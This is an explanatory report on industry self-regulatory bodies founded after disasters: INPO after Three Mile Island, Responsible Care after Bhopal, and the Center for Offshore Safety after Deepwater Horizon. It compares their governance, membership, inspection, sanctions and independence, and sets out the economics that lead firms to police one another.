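# Industry self-regulatory bodies founded after disasters: how they are set up, run and judged

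## Three disasters and the industry bodies that followed

In industry self-regulation, firms in the same industry jointly set safety rules for themselves and check, to some degree, that members follow them. Firms tend to adopt it when outsiders judge them as a group. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of the American chemical industry, King and Lenox explain that a few poor performers can lead to regulation of the whole industry, which gives the better firms a reason to do something about the worse ones.

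Three American industries set up schemes of this kind after a disaster. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. In the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India, chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. They ran it through their trade association, a body that represents an industry's interests and usually lobbies for it. The offshore oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) in 2011, the year after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The three schemes differ a good deal in how closely members' plants are inspected and in what happens to members that perform badly.

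### Three Mile Island and INPO

Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. They also feared the system was filling up with water, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage.

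Little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), known as the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, concluded that any extra cancer deaths would be too few to detect. It put the cost of the accident at $1 billion to $2 billion.

The commission had twelve members and six months, and it came to think that people and organisations were a bigger problem than equipment. Its evidence included a case that helps explain why an industry might want a common safety body. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at another plant, Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. Davis-Besse was running at 9 per cent power and was not seriously damaged. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions.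 Thirteen months later, when the Three Mile Island accident began, nobody had sent any. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's nuclear safety regulator, had also investigated the 1977 incident but had not told other utilities what the operators should have done.

The commission also complained that NRC regulations had grown so long and complicated that utilities put immense effort into complying with them and had come to treat compliance as the same thing as safety. It wanted the government to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator and to enforce stricter standards, but it did not think this would be enough. The industry, it wrote, must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission wanted a programme that set standards for management, quality assurance and operating procedures, and had independent evaluators check how well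 plants met them. It also wanted the industry to collect and analyse operating experience from every nuclear plant and pass the lessons on quickly, which had not happened after Davis-Besse.

The commission recommended industry oversight in addition to a stronger regulator, and never proposed it as a substitute. Because it had studied only one accident at one plant, it extended its criticism to the rest of the industry only to the extent that the companies it had examined were typical.

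When the report came out on 30 October 1979, the utilities were already building the body it called for. The commission mentioned the "recently created" INPO as a possible home for the programme. Loftness (1979), who ran the Washington office of the utilities' research institute, had sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on establishing INPO on 5 September. By then, Bill Lee of Duke Power was chairing a steering committee. Lee later told the NRC, in a meeting recorded in its *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), that many in the industry had come to see the need for such a body in April and May 1979.

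The utilities' leaders were working on the idea months before the commission reported, although INPO's *our history* page says the institute was "formally established in December 1979" in response to the commission's recommendations. The formal date may well be right. The inquiry was going on all that summer and may have hurried them along. Still, anyone hoping to copy INPO should notice that its founders wanted it before an official report recommended it.

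In March 1980 Lee told the NRC why the founders had created INPO. They "had equated safety with compliance with regulation", he said, and had learned from the accident that this was wrong. By then President Carter had said that the industry should set safety standards and monitor compliance with them. Lee accepted the task but preferred to speak of "benchmarks of excellence". INPO still describes its purpose in similar terms. Its own account, printed in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, says that the industry created it to promote the highest levels of safety and reliability in running nuclear plants.

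INPO's first president was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine Nautilus. In March 1980 he reported that INPO had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and a budget of $11 million for the year. Two former members of the Kemeny Commission had joined its outside advisory council. INPO now has a budget of about $110 million and some 375 staff, including those on loan.

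Wilkinson wanted people with current plant experience on every inspection team, and INPO still follows this practice. It is the standard example of peer oversight, a form of self-regulation in which people from other firms in the industry inspect a member and judge its performance. When INPO evaluates a plant, some of the people watching the operators work are on loan from competing or neighbouring utilities. INPO told the NRC that it expected to borrow about 650 such people for short assignments in 2025.

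### Bhopal and Responsible Care

On the night of 2 December 1984, a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal leaked methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, killing thousands of people. Water had entered a storage tank and set off a runaway reaction. Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while scientists working for the Indian government blamed the storage of so much of the chemical for so long, with poor instruments and controls.

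American chemical companies began to police themselves out of concern for their standing with the public. No presidential commission followed the disaster in the United States, and nobody in authority told the companies to act. In the industry's own polling, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. King and Lenox, who report these figures, add that people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company with a clean record could therefore do little for its reputation by itself.

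The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association launched Responsible Care in 1985. The American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA) and now the American Chemistry Council (ACC), usually dates its own programme to 1988, when it adopted the Canadian idea. King and Lenox date the American programme to October 1989. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, also gives 1989, and records that the association's board voted that year to make Responsible Care a condition of membership. Most likely the two dates mark two steps, first adopting the programme and then binding every member to it. The 1989 date is more useful for judging what companies had to do.

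The programme's two declared aims were to improve members' environmental, health and safety performance and, by doing so, to improve public opinion of them. It consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 practices between them, covering areas such as pollution prevention, plant safety and dealings with people who live nearby. These were management-practice standards, which specified the procedures a firm had to have but not the results it had to aim for. For instance, a company had to work at reducing its waste but could decide by how much.

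A CMA member could thus be a free rider, signing the principles and sharing any goodwill that other members' safety work earned while leaving its own plants much as they were. Economists had long expected voluntary schemes to attract firms like this, and Responsible Care in its early years had few ways to stop them. Members assessed their own progress, and at first only a consultant hired to add up the results knew how any single firm was doing.

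Nash raises a different doubt, about the programme's purpose. By 1980, after a decade of new environmental laws, managers in the chemical industry felt that government officials were running their industry. In her reading, codes like Responsible Care began mainly as a way to repair the industry's image and hold off further regulation. Pre-emption occurs when an industry programme prevents, delays or weakens a government rule. (American lawyers also use the word for federal law overriding state law.) For example, Responsible Care would have pre-empted a bill on chemical waste if legislators dropped the bill because they believed the programme already dealt with the problem. Nash's argument concerns motive, and an industry that hopes to hold off a rule may not succeed.

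### Deepwater Horizon and the Center for Offshore Safety

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst up through the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig above it. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked into the sea for almost three months. According to the National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023), every investigative report on the disaster noted that the blowout preventer, the equipment that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency, failed. Nearly all of them also found fault with the industry's safety culture.

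The state of safety management before the accident supports that second criticism. The American Petroleum Institute (API), which is the oil industry's trade association and also writes many of its technical standards, had already published a recommended practice for managing offshore safety. The government's offshore regulator had urged companies for years to adopt it, but adoption was voluntary, and the National Academies found that offshore companies had not fully embraced it.

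Shortly after the explosion, the government made the API document compulsory, so every offshore operator now needs a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS), a documented safety programme. A later rule added elements to the system and required audits by accredited outside firms. The government also split up the old regulator, which had both collected oil revenue and overseen safety, and in 2011 gave the safety work to a new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

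The board of the American Petroleum Institute (API) approved the Center for Offshore Safety (COS) in March 2011, according to SourceWatch's wiki entry *Center for offshore safety*. COS has stayed inside the API, although the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill had wanted an industry safety body independent of it. An earlier National Academies report gives the centre's stated mission as promoting the highest level of safety in offshore drilling, completions and operations through leadership, good management systems, and independent auditing and certification.

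COS's daily work is less like INPO's than that mission might suggest. It collects safety data from members, writes guides to good practice, and accredits the firms that carry out the SEMS audits, of which there were five in 2022 (World Oil, 2022). This is third-party certification, in which an outside auditor checks that a company meets a standard, and a company that passes can obtain a certificate. BSEE requires the audit whether or not the operator belongs to COS. The offshore scheme therefore grew up around a government requirement, whereas INPO's founders set out to go beyond the requirements they already had.

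### Who belongs, and how the three compare

The bodies differ more in their membership than in their mission statements. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO, though no law requires it. But Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported that only one of nine companies in a government pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Later, in July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear Newswire's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

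A chemical company must accept Responsible Care to belong to the trade association, and can avoid it by leaving. The association had about 180 members when King and Lenox studied it, and they made most of the industry's output. COS began with deepwater operators only, opened to other companies in 2015, and later cut its fee to a nominal sum to attract smaller firms. Its members account for about 60 per cent of US offshore production, according to the National Academies, and about 75 per cent of the industry by hours worked, according to World Oil.

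| | INPO | Responsible Care | COS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Founder** | US nuclear utilities, 1979 | Canadian chemical producers, 1985; the CMA (now ACC) in the US, 1988–89 | The API, 2011 |
| **Membership** | All US nuclear operators; voluntary in law | Compulsory for members of the trade association | Voluntary; about 60% of offshore production |
| **Standards** | Its own "excellence standards", set above the legal minimum | Principles and management-practice codes, without set results | API's recommended practice on SEMS, plus guides to good practice |
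| **Inspection** | Visits about every two years by teams that include staff from other utilities; monitoring in between | At first self-assessment only; optional outside verification from 1994; compulsory certification later | Audits by outside firms that COS accredits |
| **Sanctions** | Growing pressure on the chief executive and board, then suspension; results affect insurance rates | Loss of membership in principle; the association said it had expelled nobody as of 2002 | Cannot bar a firm from working offshore; the audit duty comes from BSEE |
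| **Disclosure** | Plant reports confidential to the member, with copies to the industry's insurer | At first no firm's results known even to other members; from 2000 a ranking circulated among them | Annual report of members' combined safety data |
| **Government regulator** | NRC | Chiefly the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration | BSEE |
| **Main sources** | NRC | King and Lenox; Nash | National Academies; World Oil |

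## Deciding whether an industry has reason to police itself

A founder first has to find out whether an accident at one firm costs the other firms enough that they will pay to prevent it. If nearly all the loss falls on the firm that had the accident, that firm already has good reason to be careful, and its competitors may gain some of its business.

An accident at one firm can damage other firms' reputations, because outsiders who cannot see how each company runs its plants judge them as a group. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King give the example of contaminated spinach, which hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms with no contamination.

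An industry's reputation can be treated as a commons, like a fishery or a shared pasture. A company that neglects safety keeps all the money it saves but bears only part of the damage to the industry's name, just as someone who overfishes keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the damage to the fishery. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users would therefore ruin any commons left open to them. The economist Mancur Olson had taken a similar view of voluntary associations, in which each member does better by leaving the work to the rest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found groups that had looked after fisheries, forests and groundwater themselves, where users could agree on rules, see who broke them and enforce them.

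New regulation can hurt even a firm that everybody trusts. Governments often write one rule for a whole industry because a single rule is easier to administer, or because they cannot tell the good firms from the bad. The US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the Superfund clean-up programme.

Firms may also share liability, so that one must pay part of another's bill. Insurers can have a similar but milder effect by raising everyone's premiums. After Deepwater Horizon, premiums for deepwater rigs rose by as much as 50 per cent, according to early reports cited by the presidential inquiry, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

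The kind of harm a founder is dealing with matters because firms can reduce some kinds without changing their plants. Public relations may protect a reputation, and lobbying may stop a rule. Economists have also modelled when an industry will act early to pre-empt a rule. But firms that share liability must pay the victims whatever the public thinks of them, so they save money only if accidents become rarer or smaller, or if the law changes.

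### A worked example

In a hypothetical industry of 50 firms, each firm can spend $10 million a year on a precaution that cuts its annual risk of a serious accident by 0.2 percentage points, say from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. An accident costs the firm that has it $2 billion and each of the other 49 firms $100 million.

On average, the precaution saves the firm that buys it 0.2 per cent of $2 billion, or $4 million a year. It saves the other firms 0.2 per cent of $4.9 billion, or $9.8 million a year in total. The industry therefore gains $13.8 million by spending $10 million, but no firm buys the precaution alone because the buyer gets back only $4 million. If all 50 firms buy it, each spends $10 million and gains $13.8 million, of which $9.8 million comes from the other 49 firms' precautions.

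Suppose they all agree to do this and one firm quietly stops. It saves $10 million and gives up $4 million of protection, so it gains $6 million a year while the others go on protecting it. To deter this, the expected penalty must be more than $6 million. The actual penalty must therefore exceed $12 million if inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of catching the firm, or $60 million if they have a 10 per cent chance.

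A voluntary body may struggle to impose large penalties because members can resign rather than pay. Barnett and King add that in many industries antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, stops a central body from controlling and punishing firms.

The scheme could survive some free riders. With 32 members, each would still gain $200,000 a year, though the 18 firms outside would each gain $6.4 million without doing anything. With 31 members, those inside would gain nothing. The harm an accident does to other firms matters just as much. If it cost each of them less than about $61 million, the precaution would not be worth buying even for the industry as a whole, and a founder would have no gain to offer members.

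### What chemical accidents cost other firms

Barnett and King tried to measure this harm in the chemical industry. They followed 735 listed firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000. That period starts almost five years before Bhopal and includes the first eleven years in which Responsible Care was binding on members. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions, leaks and spills, found 359 possible accidents and kept 92. They dropped accidents that injured nobody, which had not moved even the responsible firm's share price, and accidents that coincided with other company news. They also left out Bhopal as too extreme.

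For each accident, the researchers measured how far the other firms' share prices moved over five days from what their usual relationship with the market would predict. A share price reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, so this measure combines the expected effects of lost customers, new regulation and higher costs, and cannot separate them.

Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same branch of the chemical industry by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and after the programme started it was negligible. Over the whole period, the firm that had the accident lost an average of about 1.4 per cent.

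The improvement came from smaller losses at other firms after accidents at member companies. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other firms about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident elsewhere. Under the programme, that extra cost disappeared. But members fared no better than non-members when another firm had an accident, so companies that had never joined got the same protection, which is consistent with free riding.

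A difference between the periods could reflect other changes around 1990. Barnett and King checked whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the difference, but found that the time since the disaster had no significant effect. Their result for members' accidents also held when they controlled for general conditions in each year.

Later evidence is less clear. In a student thesis, *Stock Market Reactions to Industrial Disasters*, Fan examined 58 explosions at American chemical plants between 1990 and 2017 and found that competitors still lost value on average, although after minor accidents they gained more from a rival's trouble than they lost. Explosions may be worse than the typical accident in the earlier study, so both findings could be right. But it would be rash to assume that Responsible Care ended the problem.

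The losses are also small. Kalra, Henderson and Raines found in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* that even Bhopal had only a modest effect on other chemical firms' shares, and that later gains completely offset it. Barnett and King think companies created the programme partly because they feared another large accident, and do not insist that losses of this size led them to it. Remarks from the time support this view. A vice president of Dow Chemical said Bhopal had made clear that a company could have the best performance in the world and still suffer for someone else's accident.

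The study measures how investors reacted to accidents, so it can't show whether plants became safer. Investors could react less to each accident even if there were just as many accidents as before. Responsible Care's first code dealt with informing neighbours and preparing for emergencies. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said that his old fears had gone and that the company's openness mattered a great deal to him. Barnett and King think such openness explains their result, although they did not measure how much any company communicated. King and Lenox had already found that members were not cutting their pollution any faster than other firms.

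In the invented industry, protecting reputations could weaken the firms' financial reason to take the precaution. Suppose a publicity campaign halves the cost of one firm's accident to each of the others, from $100 million to $50 million. The precaution would then save the whole industry $8.9 million a year, less than the $10 million it costs. The firms would be better off running the campaign and dropping the precaution, but people living near their plants would face a higher risk.

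### Why reactor owners pay for each other's accidents

Nuclear operators share liability by law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the owner of a nuclear plant must pay the public after an accident and arranges insurance up to that limit. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If claims exceed that, every owner in the scheme must pay a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors. This charge, called a retrospective premium, falls due only after an accident. With 95 reactors taking part, it could raise about $15 billion.

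An accident with $5 billion in claims, for example, would leave reactor owners to share $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million for an accident at another company's plant. If claims exhausted the fund, a court could add up to 5 per cent to the maximum premium, and beyond that Congress would have to decide on further relief.

Owners also share the cost of damage to their plants by insuring them through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that charges less for sites with good INPO ratings.

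The law makes reactor owners share the cost of an accident at any of their plants, which gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. It does less to make owners careful with their own, because it also caps what a careless company must pay. Peer oversight can make up for some of that if owners are allowed to inspect one another's plants.

Joseph Rees's 1994 book on nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other*, quotes INPO's founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The chairman said the industry had realised that an event at any American plant would affect all of them.

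Fear for the industry's future is a better explanation than shared liability for why operators founded INPO, though shared liability probably helped to hold it together. Devanney, a blogger who favours nuclear power, traces the remark to Price-Anderson, arguing that operators set up INPO when they noticed that they were each other's insurers. The accident offers little support for this. Private insurers had $140 million available for claims and eventually paid about $71 million, so the other owners did not have to contribute. They did, however, face a collapse of confidence in their industry. Barnett and King noted in 2008 that regulators had not approved a new nuclear plant since the accident.

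### How the three industries differ

In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists reasons why other industries have found INPO hard to copy. According to Ellis, nuclear operators had all lived through the same crisis and, as regional utilities, competed less than most companies do. They also used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect.

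| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Offshore oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firms** | 26 utilities, with 104 reactors at 66 sites (2010) | About 180 members of the trade association; 735 listed firms had chemical operations at some time in 1980–2000 | About 75 operators, 17 drilling contractors and more than 1,000 other contractors (2016) |
| **Similarity** | Fixed sites and a few known designs | Many products and processes | Changing sites, geology and equipment |
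| **Competition** | Limited, mostly between regions | Strong, though firms also buy from each other | Strong, with technical secrets to protect |
| **Shared liability** | Retrospective premiums and a mutual insurer | No equivalent of Price-Anderson | No equivalent; the company responsible pays, with a cap on some damages |

The offshore figures come from the National Academies' *Sustaining Strong Safety Culture for Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (2016), and those for nuclear plants from the National Commission.

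A small industry has an advantage in policing itself because its members notice who stays away. The heads of 26 utilities can meet in one room, while a firm among a thousand contractors can avoid the work without attracting much attention.

Outsiders are more likely to blame firms that resemble the one that had the accident. *Toward an Input-Based Perspective on Categorization* (Diestre and Rajagopalan, 2014) offers a model in which investors mark down other companies that use the chemical involved in the accident. Similar firms can also learn more from each other's accidents. Operators at Three Mile Island could have learned from the stuck valve at Davis-Besse because they had the same kind of valve, while a chemical company may learn little from an accident in a process it does not use.

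Competition makes firms wary of inspectors from other companies. The head of the government's offshore agency warned the commission that inspections might expose confidential technology. Oil executives also wanted assurances that joint work on safety would not lead to antitrust claims. In chemicals, trade between firms may help self-regulation, since a large company can press its suppliers to follow the industry's code, but Barnett and King found only a few anecdotes of this.

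When Deepwater Horizon exploded, the law made the company responsible for a spill pay the whole cost of removing the oil, but capped its liability for other damages at $75 million, and other operators owed nothing. The cap did not apply to gross negligence or to breaches of certain regulations. Congress considered raising it, but smaller companies feared they could not afford the insurance, and the effort stalled.

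### Whether oil companies have a common interest

These differences have led some people to conclude that oil companies lack the common interest that brought nuclear operators together. The best evidence for this view comes from *Penalties for industrial accidents* (McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash, 2022), which used surveys of what people thought of company brands between 2007 and 2017. To estimate how BP would have fared without the spill, the paper used a weighted mix of brands whose ratings had moved like BP's beforehand. Shell made up about three-quarters of the mix.

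BP's rating fell more than 50 points below the comparison, on a scale from −100 to +100. It recovered about half the loss within 18 months but was still about 15 points below the comparison at the end of 2017. The researchers built separate comparisons, without oil companies in them, for eight other petrol brands, including Chevron, Shell and Valero, and found no noticeable loss of reputation for any of the eight. The study also found no decline in other oil and gas firms' stock market returns.

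Motorists seem to have blamed BP, but the government decides who may drill in the Gulf of Mexico, and on 28 May 2010 it suspended deepwater drilling there for all companies for six months. A judge lifted the ban in June, and the government imposed a new one in July. It ended that ban in October but issued no deepwater permits until February 2011.

Hunsader, Javine and Dickens (2012), in *The Oil Industry's Stock Price Responses to Events Surrounding the Deepwater Horizon*, measured how these decisions affected share prices. They found no significant fall when the rig exploded, and shares in drilling companies rose slightly. Around the two announcements of a ban, however, drilling companies unconnected to the rig lost about 2.1 per cent in total, and makers of machinery and equipment lost 4.4 per cent. Among the drillers, only firms working in the Gulf lost value. Refiners were unaffected.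 Sabet, Cam and Heaney (2012) also found that the ban hurt a range of oil and gas companies well beyond BP and its subcontractors.

The share-price findings do not necessarily conflict. Hunsader and colleagues looked at a few days around each announcement, while McGuire and colleagues looked for effects lasting years, and drilling companies may have recovered in between. The ban did less damage than many had predicted, and only two of the affected rigs left the Gulf.

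Offshore companies' common interest lies mainly in keeping the government's permission to drill, and some have much more at stake than others. A deepwater driller can lose months of work because of another company's blowout, while a refiner may lose nothing. Nuclear operators had a stronger and more even common interest, and the law also made them share the cost of an accident.

The nuclear operators were not always so united either. The National Commission cites Rees's finding that before Three Mile Island each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Some of the cohesion that people now credit for INPO's success must have developed after the accident, and some of it probably came from INPO. A fragmented industry could therefore become more united, though offshore oil had made little progress by May 2016. According to the National Academies' *Beyond Compliance*, COS's members then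 included 14 of about 75 operators. The report suggested that the annual fee, or having to undergo regular audits and share the results, might have put others off.

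## Choosing who runs the body and what standards it sets

Firms that agree to police themselves can set up a separate institute to run the scheme, as the nuclear operators did, or give the work to their trade association, as the chemical and oil companies did. An association already has members, committees and an income, so it can start sooner and more cheaply. But it also lobbies, and an organisation that argues against new safety rules may be reluctant to write demanding ones.

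| | INPO | Responsible Care | COS |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home** | A separate non-profit company | The chemical trade association (CMA, now ACC) | A unit of the oil trade association (API) |
| **Board** | Mainly chief executives of utilities | The association's own board of chemical executives | Up to 24 people from oil producers, contractors, service companies and industry associations, subject to API's approval |
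| **Who pays** | Utilities, according to the number of reactors they own | Members, through their dues to the association | Since 2021, no extra charge for API members and $5,000 a year for others |
| **Who lobbies** | A separate body, the Nuclear Energy Institute | The same association | The same association |
| **Published size** | 300 staff and about 60 on loan (2026) | 191 member companies (2000) | 18 member companies (2021) |

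### INPO as a separate institute

INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, according to the National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the industry safety chapter of the presidential oil spill report. If the utilities paid all of it, they paid about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. INPO had about 400 people in 2010, including those on loan, and about 360 in January 2026, according to Gallier (2026), *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an interview with one of its executives. INPO matches utilities' salaries because its inspectors have to know at least as much as the people they inspect. Government agencies often can't afford to do this.

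INPO leaves lobbying to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which INPO's *Our Partners* page calls the industry's policy organisation. When Gallier asked about proposals to relax radiation limits, the INPO executive replied that INPO was "not involved in policymaking". INPO's staff can therefore tell a utility to do more than the law requires without contradicting any lobbying by their own organisation.

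INPO is separate from the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, but it is not independent of the industry, because the same companies back both bodies. The lobby group's *Leadership* page describes a board of up to 60 people from nuclear licensees and other members, chaired by the chief executive of Entergy, which owns reactors. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has asked whether INPO can be impartial about the companies that pay for it.

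INPO does let outsiders decide one matter, the accreditation of utilities' training programmes. Each accreditation panel has five members, three of whom must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The panels draw on a pool of industry representatives, academics, training experts from other industries and people nominated by the NRC. According to Gallier's interview, accreditation is the only part of INPO's work tied directly to NRC regulation. A founder worried about impartiality could use similar panels more widely.

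Like a trade association, INPO relies on its members' money, but its members would find it hard to leave. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual that insures their plants, requires each owner to be an active INPO member or to show that it has arranged equally good oversight. No owner had tried the second option when the National Commission reported, and the commission expected the insurer's board to discuss withdrawing cover from any owner that did.

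### Responsible Care inside the chemical association

The CMA had no such hold over chemical companies. It began as an association that a handful of sulphuric acid producers formed in 1872 to protect members from harmful regulation. King and Lenox found that it was still strongly committed to this purpose when they studied Responsible Care, so the executives on its board oversaw both the lobbying and the safety programme.

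This is awkward, Nash explains, because trade associations depend on dues and worry constantly about keeping their members. A company that feels pressed to spend money on its plants may resign, and it will still benefit from much of the lobbying that the remaining members pay for. Of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States, Nash counted only about seven with environmental codes. One was API, which launched its code in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska.

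Using the association did have one large advantage. CMA members already produced most of the industry's output and presumably valued their membership for other reasons, so the board could extend Responsible Care to all of them with a single vote. A new institute would have had to recruit companies one at a time, and those with the worst plants would have had the least reason to join.

### The case for keeping API out

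The presidential commission wanted the offshore oil industry to follow the nuclear industry's example. It accepted that the American Petroleum Institute (API) had great technical expertise, but API was also the industry's main lobbyist. The commission found that API regularly resisted rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules could also make drilling more expensive.

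People from the industry told the commission that this had affected API's safety standards. One of them said the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily reach. Regulators had copied many of these standards into federal rules, so a weak industry standard could make the federal rules weak too.

API also worked by consensus, which the commission thought made it "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". Consensus can keep a standard low even if nobody intends to protect bad firms. The companies furthest from good practice would have to spend the most to reach it, so they have the strongest reason to object, and a committee that needs their agreement will tend to settle for a standard they can already meet.

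The commission's proposed institute would have had its own inspectors, working with experts on loan from member companies. It would have based its standards on the best practice worldwide, including API standards where they were good enough, and required members to hold their contractors to the same rules. Companies might have had to report their audit scores to their boards and insurers. Since there are many more offshore operations than nuclear sites, inspectors would have begun with the riskiest, such as wells in very deep water or unfamiliar rock.

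The commission also suggested that the government could keep members from leaving the institute by making participation a condition of drilling on the outer continental shelf, the seabed under federal control. The government could do this because the oil there belongs to the public, but it never has.

### What API set up instead

API rejected the commission's diagnosis on the day the report came out, 11 January 2011. An API director, quoted in Van Ryan (2011), *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, said the commission had cast doubt on an entire industry after reviewing a single incident. But API was already planning a safety body. Two weeks later its president, Jack Gerard, wrote in *A Commitment to Safety* (2011) that business planning had begun and that the body would be "independently audited". API's board approved COS in March.

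API and the commission meant different things by independence. The commission had asked for an organisation independent of API. In *Our Commitment to Safety*, Gerard (2011) announced the new centre and promised that independent outsiders would audit and certify the oil companies. A company can have an independent auditor whether or not the organisation is independent of API, so the promise did not address the commission's objection.

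In its defence, API said that its "separately funded" standards and certification arm would run the centre, and that national accreditation bodies regularly audited this arm. McIntyre (2011), a financial commentator, quoted the statement but was unconvinced, and called his article *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*. API's standards director gave Congress a fuller account in April, in the *Testimony of David Miller* (2011). He said that some 4,800 volunteers worked on API's standards, including experts from government and universities, and that people from companies outside API could serve on the committees.

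This is a reasonable answer to anyone who suspects API of writing standards in secret, but a weaker one to the commission's complaint that the standards were too easy. The audits that Miller described check whether API follows the proper procedure when it develops a standard, and a committee can follow that procedure perfectly and still agree on very little.

COS has its own charter, board and full-time staff, but API kept a good deal of control over it. According to *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023), API approves the centre's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews everything the centre produces for its members, the industry or the public. Oil workers have no representatives on the board, and the chapter suggests adding some.

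Later assessments differ on how much this matters. In June 2012 a Harvard Law School clinic urged COS to consider how to establish and maintain its independence from API's lobbyists (Hastings, Romney and colleagues, *Recommendations for Improved Oversight of Offshore Drilling*, 2012). The National Academies took a milder view in 2023. They agreed that COS was not fully independent of API, but noted that it was part of API's technical side, which API keeps separate from its advocacy. Sharing API's administration had also saved the centre money it could spend on safety. Delimatsis and colleagues concluded that although the accident had called API's role into question, API came out of the crisis with more influence over offshore safety than before.

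These judgements are compatible. The people who write COS's guides may have little to do with the lobbyists, but API's leaders are responsible for both groups, can overrule them and speak for them. In a February letter to the head of BSEE, for example, Gerard (2016) described the centre's achievements alongside API's own standards work. None of these assessments is based on an example of API weakening a particular guide, which would be needed to show that the arrangement had harmed safety. The loss of credibility is easier to see, since critics have raised the same objection for more than a decade.

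COS has also had trouble attracting members. In March 2021 it had 18 members, including 11 of the roughly 60 operators on the outer continental shelf. Delimatsis and colleagues describe membership as compulsory for API members that operate offshore. Winter, an API staff member, implies in *Safety first, safety always* (2022) that they had a choice, since they had to pay separate dues to join until 2021. Dropping this charge and cutting the fee for companies outside API brought in some smaller firms, but presumably also made COS more dependent on API for money.

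The members are mostly large companies, so they do much more of the work than their number suggests. They accounted for 78 per cent of the hours worked offshore in 2024, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a specialist blog. That would be about 55 million of the 70 million hours in BSEE's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). But the blog also names important companies that are not members, including the operators LLOG and W&T and the drilling contractors Noble, Seadrill and Transocean. Transocean ran the Deepwater Horizon rig and employed nine of the eleven workers who died on it.

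On 10 July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE with the bureau that leases the seabed to form the Marine Minerals Administration. This partly undid the government's split of its offshore regulator after the disaster.

### What the three sets of standards require

INPO's standards, which it calls performance objectives and criteria, set out how an excellent plant should run, whether or not the law requires it. Some concern attitudes. *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture*, for instance, defines safety culture as the values and behaviour, modelled by leaders and adopted by everyone else, that put nuclear safety first. These principles apply to everyone from the board of directors down.

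Nobody can check a standard like that by ticking boxes, and INPO discourages its members from trying. Its inspectors have to watch people work and form a judgement, which is one reason they need to be experts. INPO also tracks results, including the performance of safety systems and workers' radiation doses. In 2020 it adopted a ten-year goal of halving "consequential events", its name for incidents that could lead to more serious ones. The industry has beaten the target every year so far, according to the executive Gallier interviewed.

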